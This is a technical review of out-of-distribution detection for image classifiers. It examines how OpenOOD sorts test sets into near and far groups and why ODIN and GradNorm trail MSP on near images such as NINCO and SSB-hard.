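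Zhang and colleagues say that their near groups keep covariate shift low because each includes a set from the same source as the ID images. For ImageNet, that set is SSB-hard. The near average also includes NINCO, which mostly comes from other sources, so a detector that reacts to an image's source has more source differences to detect on NINCO than on SSB-hard.

But the source of the images cannot fully explain what makes a test set near. The 10,000 plant photographs in the far group come from iNaturalist, as do 37 of NINCO's 64 classes. If detectors do much better on the plants than on NINCO, the reason may be the subject matter and is unlikely to be the shared website.

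### Grouping by results: ImageNet

Because ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which test sets were close to it in meaning. They instead classed a test set as near if detectors performed poorly on it.

This makes one of the benchmark's findings partly circular. Zhang and colleagues report that AUROC is often much lower on the near group than on the far group, and they conclude that the groups differ in difficulty for all detectors. But anyone who sorts test sets by difficulty will find a gap between the hard and easy ones, so the gap alone cannot show that closeness to ImageNet, in meaning or appearance, makes images harder to detect.

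The circularity is only partial, because there are reasons to call both near sets near that don't depend on the benchmark's results. Vaze and colleagues chose the classes in SSB-hard for their closeness to ImageNet in the WordNet tree, and NINCO contains classes chosen to be difficult, such as the fur seal. Grouping by results also doesn't guarantee that every detector does worse on the near group. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same five OOD sets on a classifier for 200 of ImageNet's classes, RankFeat, another post-hoc detector, had an AUROC of 56.9% on the near group and 38.2% on the far group.

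### How the labels moved

In the first version of the benchmark, the near group for ImageNet contained entirely different sets. Version 1.5 moved two of those sets from near to far. According to the project page of OpenOOD (2022), version 1 was accepted in October 2022 and version 1.5 was released in June 2023.

| Set | Version 1 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | near | far |
| OpenImage-O | near | far |
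| Species | near | not used |
| ImageNet-O | near | not used |
| Textures | far | far |
| MNIST and SVHN | far | not used |
| SSB-hard | not used | near |
| NINCO | not used | near |

The plant photographs in iNaturalist were as similar to ImageNet's photographs as before, but the test sets they were compared with had changed. A color photograph of a plant is close to ImageNet compared with handwritten digits and house numbers, but not compared with a photograph of a fur seal. For CIFAR, where content decided the grouping, the near sets stayed the same and only one far set changed, with house numbers replacing pictures of clothing.

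The change of test sets matters for ODIN and GradNorm in particular. On the near group of version 1, *OpenOOD* reported an AUROC of 75.7% for GradNorm, 73.2% for ODIN and 69.3% for MSP, all with a ResNet-50. On the near group of version 1.5, MSP scores higher than both. Someone who read only the 2022 results would conclude that the gradient and perturbation methods are better than the baseline on near images.

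MSP's low score in 2022 may also come partly from how ImageNet-O, one of the four near sets in version 1, was chosen. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that it consists of images that had received high confidence from a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. High confidence on an OOD image is exactly the error that MSP makes. The network in the benchmark was trained on all 1,000 classes, but it has the same architecture and probably makes many of the same mistakes.

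Recent papers use the labels in both ways. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, lists iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near, along with SSB-hard and NINCO, and says that the division is based on similarity of meaning. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows version 1.5 and says that the ImageNet groups reflect difficulty. Two papers that report "near-OOD" results for ImageNet may therefore have used different test images.

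### Measuring distance without a detector

One way to avoid this circularity is to measure how close each test set is to the training data before running any detector. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* does this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which turns each image into a list of numbers. The study computes four distances for every pair of ID and OOD sets. Two compare the sets as a whole, without using the classes. The third measures how far the OOD images are from the average image of the nearest ID class, and the fourth measures how well they match the names of the ID classes. A clustering algorithm then sorts the test sets into near, mid and far.

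Under this method, the label depends on both the training set and the test set. House numbers are mid when the classifier was trained on CIFAR, but far when it was trained on TinyImageNet. Two different clustering algorithms produced the same groups in all 12 configurations, but the boundaries between groups are not sharp. The average silhouette score, which measures how clearly clusters separate and has a maximum of 1, was 0.46.

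*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) applied a similar approach to object detection, in which a model also has to locate the objects in an image. It first removed images that overlapped with the training categories and sorted the rest into near and far. It then used CLIP to check similarity and arrived at three levels, called near, far and farther.

CLIP distances remove the circularity, but they don't show which kind of closeness matters. They depend on both a picture's content and its style, so a test set can be distant because it has new classes, an unusual style or both.

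### Which comparisons survive

The ImageNet groups can still show which detectors lose the most. An invented example with two detectors and five test sets illustrates this using AUROCs in percent.

| | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D | Set E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector P | 72 | 78 | 84 | 86 | 85 |
| Detector Q | 68 | 74 | 90 | 93 | 90 |
| Average | 70 | 76 | 87 | 89.5 | 87.5 |

Sets A and B have the lowest averages, so they form the near group. Across both detectors, the near average is 73% and the far average is 88%. The near average has to be lower because the sets were sorted by average, but the sorting doesn't explain why Q drops 20 points from the far group to the near group while P drops only 10, or why Q leads on the far group and trails on the near one. If Q had scored 76% on set A and 82% on set B, those two sets would still have the lowest averages, but Q would beat P in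 both groups.

ODIN and GradNorm resemble Q, and MSP resembles P. ODIN and GradNorm do perform worse than MSP on the near sets, although the way the test sets are grouped causes part of the overall drop.

The grouping may still bias the comparison somewhat. If most of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues examined fail on the same kinds of image, the sets with those images end up in the near group, and a detector with different weaknesses looks robust by comparison. Results for single sets are less affected by this, especially for SSB-hard, whose classes Vaze and colleagues picked from the WordNet tree without using any detector.

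## How much do the scores fall on near test sets?

GradNorm became known through a 2021 comparison by Huang and colleagues. They tested five detectors, using a 101-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K, on four OOD sets: species photographs from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN, scenes from Places, and textures. One of the five, the Mahalanobis detector, measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each training class. The first five columns give FPR95 and the last gives AUROC, all in percent.

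| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.69 | 79.98 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 | 79.29 |
| ODIN | 62.69 | 71.67 | 76.27 | 81.31 | 72.99 | 82.56 |
| Energy score | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 | 82.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.34 | 88.43 | 89.75 | 52.23 | 81.69 | 62.02 |
| GradNorm | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 | 86.31 |

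GradNorm's average FPR95 was 22 points lower than MSP's and 16 points lower than the energy score's. Textures was the only test set on which another detector beat it. GradNorm again had the lowest average FPR95 on a second network, DenseNet-121, at 41.00% against 51.29% for the energy score and 64.47% for MSP. Its lead in AUROC on that network was much smaller, at 88.07% against 87.30% for the energy score.

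None of these four sets is in a near group in OpenOOD v1.5, so the 2021 results don't show how well GradNorm detects unfamiliar images that are hard to tell from ImageNet's.

### The lead reverses

In 2023 Zhang and colleagues published near and far averages for 19 post-hoc detectors on a standard pretrained ResNet-50. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) lists the matching FPR95 values and the results for each test set, taken from the benchmark's public leaderboard and the original papers. The table shows the ImageNet-1K results in percent.

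| Detector | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Drop in AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 | 9.21 | 65.68 | 51.45 |
| Maximum logit | 76.46 | 89.57 | 13.11 | 67.82 | 38.22 |
| ODIN | 74.75 | 89.47 | 14.72 | 72.50 | 43.96 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 90.25 | 17.29 | 78.89 | 47.92 |

GradNorm beats MSP by 5.0 points of AUROC on the far group, and ODIN beats MSP by 4.2. Both trail MSP on the near group, GradNorm by 3.1 points and ODIN by 1.3. GradNorm puts about 10% of the ID–OOD pairs in the wrong order on the far group and 27% on the near group, compared with 15% and 24% for MSP.

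Both methods' near results look worse under FPR95. GradNorm accepts 79% of the near OOD images, compared with 66% for MSP. On the far images, GradNorm has a slightly higher AUROC than the maximum logit but a worse FPR95, accepting 48% of them compared with 38% for the maximum logit.

### Other detectors fall just as far

ViM and KNN neither use gradients nor change the input, and they also score much lower on near images than on far ones. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that gradient and perturbation detectors are unusually bad at near images. ViM, which checks how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the directions that training images mainly use, drops from 92.68% on the far group to 72.08% on the near group. KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, drops from 90.18% to 71.10%. Both lose more than GradNorm does and score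 below it on the near group.

Of the 18 post-hoc detectors that Zhang and colleagues compared with MSP on ImageNet-1K, 14 beat it on the far group and six beat it on the near group. Eight detectors, namely ODIN, GradNorm, ViM, KNN, the energy score, OpenMax, DICE and SHE, beat MSP on far images but lose to it on near ones. GradNorm's score falls 17.29 points from the far group to the near group, the eighth largest drop among the 19 detectors, counting MSP. ODIN's drop is the eleventh largest.

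MSP's score drops less than that of any other detector except RankFeat, which is close to chance on both groups. An explanation of the reversal therefore has to account for both the small drop for MSP and the large drops for the others. An explanation that applies only to gradients would leave out most of the detectors that show the pattern.

A detector's score can drop a lot and still beat MSP's. ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer and adjusts the rest, falls from 95.74% to 78.17%. This drop is slightly larger than GradNorm's, but ASH starts so high that it still beats MSP by two points on the near group.

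### The pattern on smaller benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also tested the detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (200 of ImageNet's classes). For these datasets, they trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, three times and averaged the results. Each cell below gives the near AUROC followed by the far AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
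| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 / 91.10 | 81.05 / 79.67 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 76.46 / 89.57 |
| ODIN | 82.87 / 87.96 | 79.90 / 79.28 | 80.27 / 91.71 | 74.75 / 89.47 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 / 57.55 | 70.13 / 69.14 | 72.75 / 84.26 | 72.96 / 90.25 |

ODIN follows the pattern fairly consistently. It scores lower than MSP on the near group of all four benchmarks, though by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, and higher on the far group of three. The exception is CIFAR-10, where ODIN's far average combines very different results. It scores higher than MSP on handwritten digits (95.24% to 92.63%) but lower on house numbers (84.58% to 91.46%).

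GradNorm beats MSP in only one of the eight comparisons, the far group of ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-1K is also the only dataset in the table where GradNorm does well on far images and badly on near ones. On CIFAR-10 it is barely better than guessing on either group, so its score has little room to fall from far to near. On CIFAR-100 its near score is a point higher than its far score.

The CIFAR-10 result also conflicts with the AUROC of 99.5% that Igoe and colleagues measured for GradNorm with house numbers as OOD. The OpenOOD leaderboard lists 53.91% for the same pair of datasets, with a standard deviation of 6.36 points across the three training runs. The difference probably comes from the networks or from how the two teams prepared the images and implemented the score. A single GradNorm result on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence about the method in general.

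ImageNet-200 is a more useful comparison because it uses the same five OOD sets as ImageNet-1K. On the far group, GradNorm beats MSP by five points on ImageNet-1K but trails it by almost six on ImageNet-200. Even on iNaturalist, GradNorm's best set on ImageNet-1K, it reaches only 86.06%, compared with 92.80% for MSP. The OOD photographs are the same in both benchmarks, so GradNorm's success depends on the classifier as well as on how different the photographs look. The benchmarks differ in both the number of classes and the network, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. On the transformers that Yahiaoui and colleagues list, GradNorm falls below 50% on both the near and far groups.

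### One set accounts for most of GradNorm's near deficit

On ImageNet-1K, GradNorm's near deficit comes almost entirely from NINCO and hardly at all from SSB-hard. These are the AUROCs for ResNet-50, as Yahiaoui and colleagues list them:

| Detector | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) | OpenImage-O (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.09 | 79.95 | 88.41 | 82.43 | 84.86 |
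| Maximum logit | 72.51 | 80.41 | 91.17 | 88.39 | 89.17 |
| ODIN | 71.74 | 77.77 | 91.17 | 89.00 | 88.23 |
| GradNorm | 71.90 | 74.02 | 93.89 | 92.05 | 84.82 |

On SSB-hard, all four detectors score within a point of one another. GradNorm trails MSP by 0.19 points, which is too little to rank them. The ImageNet-1K results come from a single pretrained network, and GradNorm's SSB-hard score on ImageNet-200 has a standard deviation of 0.43 points between training runs. The gap widens to 5.93 points on NINCO, where MSP scores almost eight points higher than on SSB-hard and GradNorm only two.

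The FPR95 results are similar. On SSB-hard, GradNorm accepts 78.24% of the OOD images and MSP accepts 74.49%. On NINCO, GradNorm accepts 79.54%, ODIN 68.16%, and MSP 56.88%.

SSB-hard comes from the same image family as ImageNet, while most of NINCO doesn't. If closeness to ImageNet's photographs were enough to put GradNorm behind MSP, the gap should be at least as large on SSB-hard as on NINCO. The ImageNet-200 results complicate this argument. The gap is again larger on NINCO, at 12.9 points, but GradNorm now also trails MSP on SSB-hard, by 8.3 points, instead of tying with it.

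When Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced NINCO in 2023, they did not test ODIN or GradNorm on it. The NINCO scores for both methods come from OpenOOD. Later papers often copy these scores instead of running the methods again. For ODIN on ImageNet-200, for example, *Mining the Shadows* (2026) has the same averages (80.27% and 91.71%) and standard deviations as Zhang and colleagues. Matching numbers in several papers therefore don't show that several teams have confirmed them.

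The far group is just as uneven. GradNorm leads MSP by 5.5 points on iNaturalist and by 9.6 on Textures, the two sets that Huang and colleagues also used. Their 2021 result mostly holds in OpenOOD, even though the network is different. GradNorm's advantage over MSP in FPR95 went from 13.7 points in 2021 to 11.3 in OpenOOD on iNaturalist, and from 21.3 to 17.6 on Textures.

On OpenImage-O, GradNorm and MSP have almost the same AUROC, but GradNorm's FPR95 is much worse, at 68.46% against 50.13%. On ImageNet-1K overall, GradNorm is clearly better than MSP on plants and textures, about equal by AUROC on SSB-hard and OpenImage-O, and clearly worse on NINCO. Grouping the test sets into near and far hides these differences. The grouping describes ODIN better, since ODIN beats MSP on all three far sets and loses to it on both near ones.

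### What does ODIN's pixel step add?

The benchmark results don't separate the effects of ODIN's temperature and its pixel step. Comparing ODIN with the maximum logit gives a rough idea, because the maximum logit also avoids the softmax at T = 1 but doesn't change the image. The table gives ODIN's AUROC minus the maximum logit's, in points.

| Group | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
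|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | −4.65 | −1.15 | −2.63 | −1.71 |
| Far | −3.14 | −0.39 | +0.60 | −0.10 |

ODIN is worse on every near group. On the far groups it ranges from three points worse to slightly better. On ImageNet-1K, the two detectors have the same AUROC on iNaturalist, while ODIN is 0.6 points better on Textures and 0.9 points worse on OpenImage-O. If the pixel step alone caused these differences, it would be useless or harmful in most cases and would do the most harm on near images.

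They don't measure it alone, for two reasons. The first is that ODIN without the pixel step ranks images at high temperature by the top logit minus the mean logit, and the maximum logit doesn't subtract the mean. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a score called LogitGap that makes the subtraction explicit. It averages the distances from the top logit to each of the others. For C classes this works out as

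LogitGap = (1/(C − 1)) · Σₖ (z_max − zₖ) = (C/(C − 1)) · (z_max − z̄)

The factor C/(C − 1) is the same for every image, so LogitGap over all classes produces the same ranking as high-temperature ODIN with ε = 0. The LogitGap team, which is separate from ODIN's, observed that ID and OOD images often have similar mean logits. If the mean is nearly constant, the maximum logit alone gives almost the same ranking as the maximum minus the mean.

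We should expect this in ordinary classifiers too. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has a slope of pₖ − yₖ with respect to logit k, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The pₖ and the yₖ each sum to 1, so the slopes sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the last layer's class weights, except through weight decay, which shrinks it. The mean logit depends on the features only through that average, so it should stay small and vary little between images.

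The second, more serious reason is that OpenOOD picks ODIN's settings by their AUROC on validation images, and for ImageNet the OOD validation images come from OpenImage-O, a far set. A temperature or step size that works well on those images may work poorly on near ones. According to Regmi, the benchmark's options for the step size ε also don't include zero, so tuning cannot turn off the pixel step. If tuning picks a low temperature, ODIN behaves more like perturbed MSP than perturbed maximum logit.

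TempScale helps with this last problem. It is MSP with the temperature adjusted so that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, and it leaves the image unchanged. It beats ODIN on the near group of all four benchmarks, by 5.2 points on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on CIFAR-100, 3.4 on ImageNet-200 and 2.4 on ImageNet-1K. Two detectors that use the logits without a perturbation therefore beat ODIN on near images, so the pixel step probably lowers ODIN's near scores. Measuring by how much would require a run with ε = 0 and the temperature held fixed.

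LogitGap's own results support this. On CIFAR-10 it averages 88.9% on the two near sets, six points more than ODIN. Part of that difference may come from the standard version using only the largest fifth of the logits, a choice made because Liang, Hou and colleagues found that the lowest ones mostly add noise.

### The best near scores in 2026

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found a best near AUROC of 82.16% on ImageNet-1K, using ASH on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes each training image with altered copies of itself. The best near score Yahiaoui and colleagues list for ResNet-50 without retraining is 81.36%, from SCALE, a 2024 refinement of ASH.

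SCALE also improves on MSP much more on the far group than on the near group. On the far group it scores 96.53% to MSP's 85.23%, which reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs by 77%. The reduction on the near group is only 22%. Zhang and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that near scores were improving more slowly than far ones, and suggested that this was partly because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far sets.

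Papers from 2026 report higher near scores on other networks, but MSP often does better on those networks too, so the table includes MSP's near AUROC on the same network. The bounding-box score of Yahiaoui and colleagues records the range of activations that groups of training images produce and measures how often or how far a new image falls outside those ranges. GEN computes its score from the softmax probabilities, and PLUS combines an existing detector's score with a second signal.

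| Method | Source | Near AUROC | MSP on the same network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding-box score, ResNet-50 | Yahiaoui and colleagues | 78.60 | 76.02 | 2.6 |
| SCALE, ResNet-50 | Yahiaoui and colleagues | 81.36 | 76.02 | 5.3 |
| Bounding-box score, Swin-T (a transformer) | Yahiaoui and colleagues | 83.02 | 76.75 | 6.3 |
| Variant of GEN | *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) | 84.74 | 80.65 | 4.1 |
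| GEN with PLUS | *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) | 84.95 | 78.28 | 6.7 |

None of these methods beats MSP by more than seven points. In the last row, GEN alone reaches 82.96%, so PLUS adds two points. On ResNet-50, however, GEN is less than a point better than MSP, so the choice of network can matter as much as the choice of detector. Even GEN with PLUS accepts 52.62% of the near OOD images at the usual threshold. It does better on NINCO, with an AUROC of 88.59%, than on SSB-hard, with 81.32%.

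On the smaller benchmarks, the best near scores come from changing how the network learns. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give flat predictions on extra OOD images. In the 2023 results it had the highest near AUROC on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, at 94.82%, 88.30% and 84.84%. Much of the gain depends on whether the extra images resemble the test images. For CIFAR-10, Liang, Hou and colleagues list an AUROC of 99.25% for outlier exposure on TinyImageNet, which resembles the extra images, but only 90.81% on CIFAR-100. In *RankOOD*, Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025) retrain the network without extra OOD images. They teach it the usual ranking of all the classes for each correct answer, so that an unfamiliar image stands out by breaking that ranking. Of the 34 other methods they compare on average near and far FPR95, only outlier exposure does better.

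Large modern networks have the highest scores on SSB-hard. Rozumnyi and colleagues took the best of their 21 post-hoc detectors for each of eight ImageNet classifiers. The AUROCs on SSB-hard range from 78.3% to 92.7% and average 86.2%. ViM on a large version of EVA-02 reaches the 92.7%, with an FPR95 of 33.1%. On the ResNet-50 in OpenOOD, ViM reaches only 65.54% on SSB-hard.

These scores are somewhat optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues selected the detector by its result on the test set, which nobody can do in practice. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has also been trained on SSB-hard's classes. The same EVA-02 network scores lower on some other near images, with a best AUROC of only 84.2% on the mislabeled ImageNet photographs that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected.

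## Does similarity of meaning explain the failures?

A fur seal has flippers, whiskers and wet fur, like a sea lion. A network that recognizes sea lions by these features will also respond to them in a fur seal, so the two animals produce similar feature vectors and logits. MSP stays high for the fur seal, and so does the feature norm in GradNorm. ODIN's pixel step probably raises confidence by about the same amount for both animals, because the same parts of the network respond to them. If this happens on near-distribution images, the detectors fail because the quantities they use barely differ from their in-distribution values.

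Similar features could explain why almost every detector scores lower on near images than on far ones. They don't explain as easily why ODIN and GradNorm score lower than MSP, since MSP depends on the same features.

### Familiar features in unfamiliar objects

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that the maximum logit works mainly because unfamiliar objects lack familiar features, and much less because the network responds to new ones. To test this, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and tested it on seven others, including cats, cars and buses. To find out which features responded to the objects themselves, they blurred the objects in the familiar images but left the backgrounds sharp. Then they measured how much these features lowered the top logit of each unfamiliar image, compared with the average for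 familiar images of the predicted class.

In the unfamiliar image with the lowest top logit, object-related features lowered the logit by about 7.5. Of this, 6.2 came from features that normally respond to the object and count in favor of the class. Across all 857 unfamiliar images, such features accounted for nearly all of the variation in the score. In the images with the highest scores, they raised the logit above its usual level, so a detector that depends on missing features will accept those images.

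The number of active features showed a similar pattern. In a network trained on six of CIFAR-10's classes, images from those classes had an average of about ten features with an activation above 1, and images from the other four had about six. All ten classes come from the same collection, so a change of source can't explain the difference. The feature norm can therefore help distinguish new classes from old ones even when the style of the images stays the same, provided that the new classes share few features with the old ones.

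*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) applies the same idea to anomaly detection, a related task. Methods that use only familiar features consistently miss anomalies when the pretrained network captures their new features poorly.

Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, tested how a new class's closeness to the training classes affects detection. They trained networks from scratch on photographs of 745 bird species from iNaturalist. The OOD images came from the same website and showed species at seven taxonomic distances, from birds of the same genus to plants. They repeated this with 1,501 insect species in a second benchmark. They compared MSP and the maximum logit with scores based on disagreement among several networks and scores based on distance to the nearest training image.

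The best score depended heavily on taxonomic distance, and scores based on logits and softmax probabilities did best on the closest species. This is good evidence that similarity can change which detector performs best, because the photographs all came from the same source. Lang and colleagues didn't test ODIN or GradNorm, but KNN, which beats MSP only on the far group in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K results, is also a nearest-neighbor score.

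They also tried to remove the cause by discouraging the network, during training, from learning features that reveal a species' broader group, such as its family, so that related species would share fewer features. This improved AUROC on closely related species by up to 2% in relative terms. The gain is in the expected direction but small, so either the training removed few of the shared features or those features are only part of the problem.

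### The hardest classes in NINCO

If similarity causes the failures, they should be concentrated in classes with a close relative in ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues reported results for each class of NINCO with a Vision Transformer and the Mahalanobis detector, the combination with the lowest average error. Five of the classes that it handled badly all have such a relative:

| OOD class | ImageNet class it resembles | Images wrongly accepted |
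|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | barn spider | 91% |
| Donut | bagel | 84% |
| Chicken quesadilla | burrito | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | carbonara | 69% |

People would also find the fur seal and the spider hard to tell apart from their relatives, but they rarely mistake a donut for a bagel. A second network, a ConvNeXt, seldom did better on the classes where the transformer failed. It also missed some classes that the transformer detected, such as the long-tailed silverfish, so the difficulty of a class depends partly on the network.

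These results fit the similarity explanation, but they don't explain why MSP beats GradNorm on NINCO. With the same kind of network, MSP classified every fur seal image as in-distribution, so no other detector could do worse on that class. GradNorm's deficit must therefore come from classes that MSP detects at least some of the time.

On the transformer, the maximum logit had a lower average error than MSP, but the improvement came from easier classes. On the hardest classes, the two were about equal. To explain why GradNorm does worse than MSP, we need to find a kind of unfamiliar image that gets a low MSP score but a high GradNorm score.

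### What GradNorm's output factor misses

An image that resembles several known classes could lower MSP sharply while hardly changing GradNorm's output factor, the part that depends on the predicted probabilities. For example, given a photograph of an unfamiliar dog breed, the classifier might divide its probability among five known breeds.

The reason is that the output factor equals twice the total excess of the probabilities above 1/C:

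output factor = 2 · Σ (pₖ − 1/C), summed over the classes with pₖ > 1/C

With 1,000 classes, a probability of 0.2 is already far above 1/C. The table shows calculated values for some invented predictions.

| Prediction over 1,000 classes | MSP | Output factor |
|---|---|---|
| All the probability on one class | 1.00 | 1.998 |
| 0.9 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.90 | 1.798 |
| 0.2 on each of five classes | 0.20 | 1.990 |
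| 0.01 on each of 100 classes | 0.01 | 1.800 |
| 0.001 on every class | 0.001 | 0 |

The five-way split gets a higher output factor than the prediction with 90% confidence, and even a split among 100 classes gets a slightly higher one. The even spread in the second row is an extreme case, because a real classifier usually gives most of the remaining probability to a few similar-looking classes. If the remaining 0.1 went to a single class, the output factor would be 1.996. When a few classes hold nearly all the probability, the factor stays close to 2 and GradNorm ranks images almost entirely by their feature norm.

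ODIN has a similar weakness at high temperature, where its score depends mainly on the top logit minus the mean logit. Suppose one of 1,000 logits is 15 and the rest are 0. If four more logits rise to 15, the top logit minus the mean falls only from 14.985 to 14.925, while MSP falls from 1.00 to 0.20.

This weakness may help on far images. For an image unlike any known class, the classifier could spread its probability over hundreds of classes, which would lower the output factor. An ordinary photograph that fits two or three classes would keep a high output factor, whereas MSP would give both images low scores. On near images, the weakness hurts only if the classifier splits its probability among a few classes more often for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

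In the ImageNet test by Igoe and colleagues, the output factor alone beat MSP on all four OOD sets, by 4.8 AUROC points on SUN scenes and by 0.9 to 2.2 points on the others. This fits the prediction for far images, but none of the four is a near set. Running the output factor alone on SSB-hard and NINCO would test the prediction directly and need only one forward pass per image.

The number of classes provides an indirect test. With ten classes, 1/C is 0.1, and the output factor is 1.0 for the five-way split and 1.6 for the prediction with 90% confidence. The factor therefore distinguishes the confused prediction from the confident one, and GradNorm should have less trouble on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-1K. In OpenOOD, however, GradNorm trails MSP on the near group by 33.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by only 3.1 on ImageNet-1K.

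On CIFAR-10 the output factor is also nearly a rescaled MSP. GradNorm does much worse than MSP there, so the feature norm must be canceling most of the output factor's signal, presumably because the norm is often larger for unfamiliar images in those networks. However, Dietterich and Guyer found fewer strongly activated features for new classes in their own CIFAR-10 network, so how useful the feature norm is seems to vary between networks.

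The maximum logit gives another reason to doubt the calculation. It ignores competing classes, yet on the near group with ResNet-50 its AUROC is slightly higher than MSP's, though its FPR95 is slightly worse. So, at least on this network, a detector can miss the confusion among related classes without falling clearly behind MSP in AUROC. Missing that confusion may contribute to GradNorm's deficit on ImageNet, but it can't explain the much larger deficit on CIFAR-10.

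### Classes graded by difficulty

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared scores across 525 ImageNet classifiers in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*. They took their OOD images from ImageNet-21K after removing the ImageNet-1K classes, any classes above or below those in the WordNet tree, and pairs that usually appear together, such as pool balls and pool tables.

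For each combination of a network and a score, they built a separate benchmark:

1. Take 200 images of each remaining class, and compute the average score on 150 of them.
2. Sort the classes by this average. A high average means that the detector finds the class familiar, so the class is hard to detect.
3. Form 11 overlapping or separate groups of 1,000 classes, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10), and test the detector on the 50 images per class that were left out.

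With MSP, detection fell to near chance at level 10. Part of this drop results from how the benchmark was constructed, as in OpenOOD's ImageNet groups, so the drop doesn't show that similarity of meaning makes a class hard to detect.

The viceroy butterfly looks so much like the monarch, an ImageNet class, that every network labeled more than half of the viceroy pictures as monarchs. The viceroy reached level 10 for most or all of the networks. But most other classes appeared at every level, depending on the network. A class's meaning is the same for every network, so meaning alone can't determine how hard the class is to detect.

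CLIP, which matches images with text, shows that similar meaning and similar appearance can have different effects. The best CLIP model had a higher average AUROC than 96% of the other networks, but at level 10 it was below the median. Galil and colleagues suggest that the wording of the class names causes some of its errors. For example, "viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly" share a word, but so do the names of butterflies that look quite different. An ordinary classifier doesn't use the class names, so it is more likely to confuse butterflies that look alike.

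The results for ODIN seem to contradict OpenOOD's. ODIN improved on MSP for most of the 525 networks. On ViT-L/32-384, a large Vision Transformer, the gain in AUROC grew from 0.4% at the easiest level to 9% at the hardest. For some other networks, ODIN did worse as the classes became harder.

The settings probably explain much of the disagreement. Galil and colleagues chose T = 2 and ε = 0.00001, the temperature and step size that gave the best average across all difficulty levels on seven networks. If the pixel scale is the same, this step is 140 times smaller than the usual 0.0014. Their version of ODIN is therefore close to MSP at a slightly higher temperature. When Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on the held-out classes of CIFAR-100 in 2017, the best settings for their DenseNet were also close to plain MSP. In both cases, tuning on classes similar to the training classes reduced the pixel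 step to almost nothing.

Results for two other scores are relevant to the calculation for GradNorm. The maximum logit did worse than MSP on most of the 525 networks, so ignoring the competition among classes may hurt detection more on other networks than it does on OpenOOD's ResNet-50. Entropy, which measures how spread out the whole prediction is, had a better median result than MSP at every level except 7, 8 and 9. The dip at those levels fits the idea that scores sensitive to the small probabilities lose their advantage on hard classes, but the recovery at level 10 doesn't.

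MSP may have an advantage on the hardest classes because detecting them resembles detecting ordinary mistakes. At most levels, a network's accuracy was the best predictor of how well it detected OOD images. At level 10, the best predictor was how well its confidence separated correct predictions from wrong ones on familiar images. MSP was designed for that task as well as for OOD detection.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 38.2% of the images they could judge in this benchmark. For instance, the OOD classes include "orange tree", although "orange" is an ImageNet class. A good classifier will be confident about such images, which raises the average score of their class, so they are probably concentrated in the upper levels. If so, detectors perform near chance at level 10 partly because they correctly accept images that contain ImageNet objects but are labeled OOD.

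### Do the features contain the answer?

A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K could identify most of the fur seals in NINCO, so the photographs contain enough information to distinguish fur seals from sea lions. Either the ImageNet-1K classifier's features lack this information, or the detector doesn't use it.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both happen. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and its training doesn't encourage it to learn others. Its confidence measures how strongly it favors a label, not whether the image belongs to any of its classes.

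A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, which it had never been trained to tell apart. The Mahalanobis detector separated the unfamiliar dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

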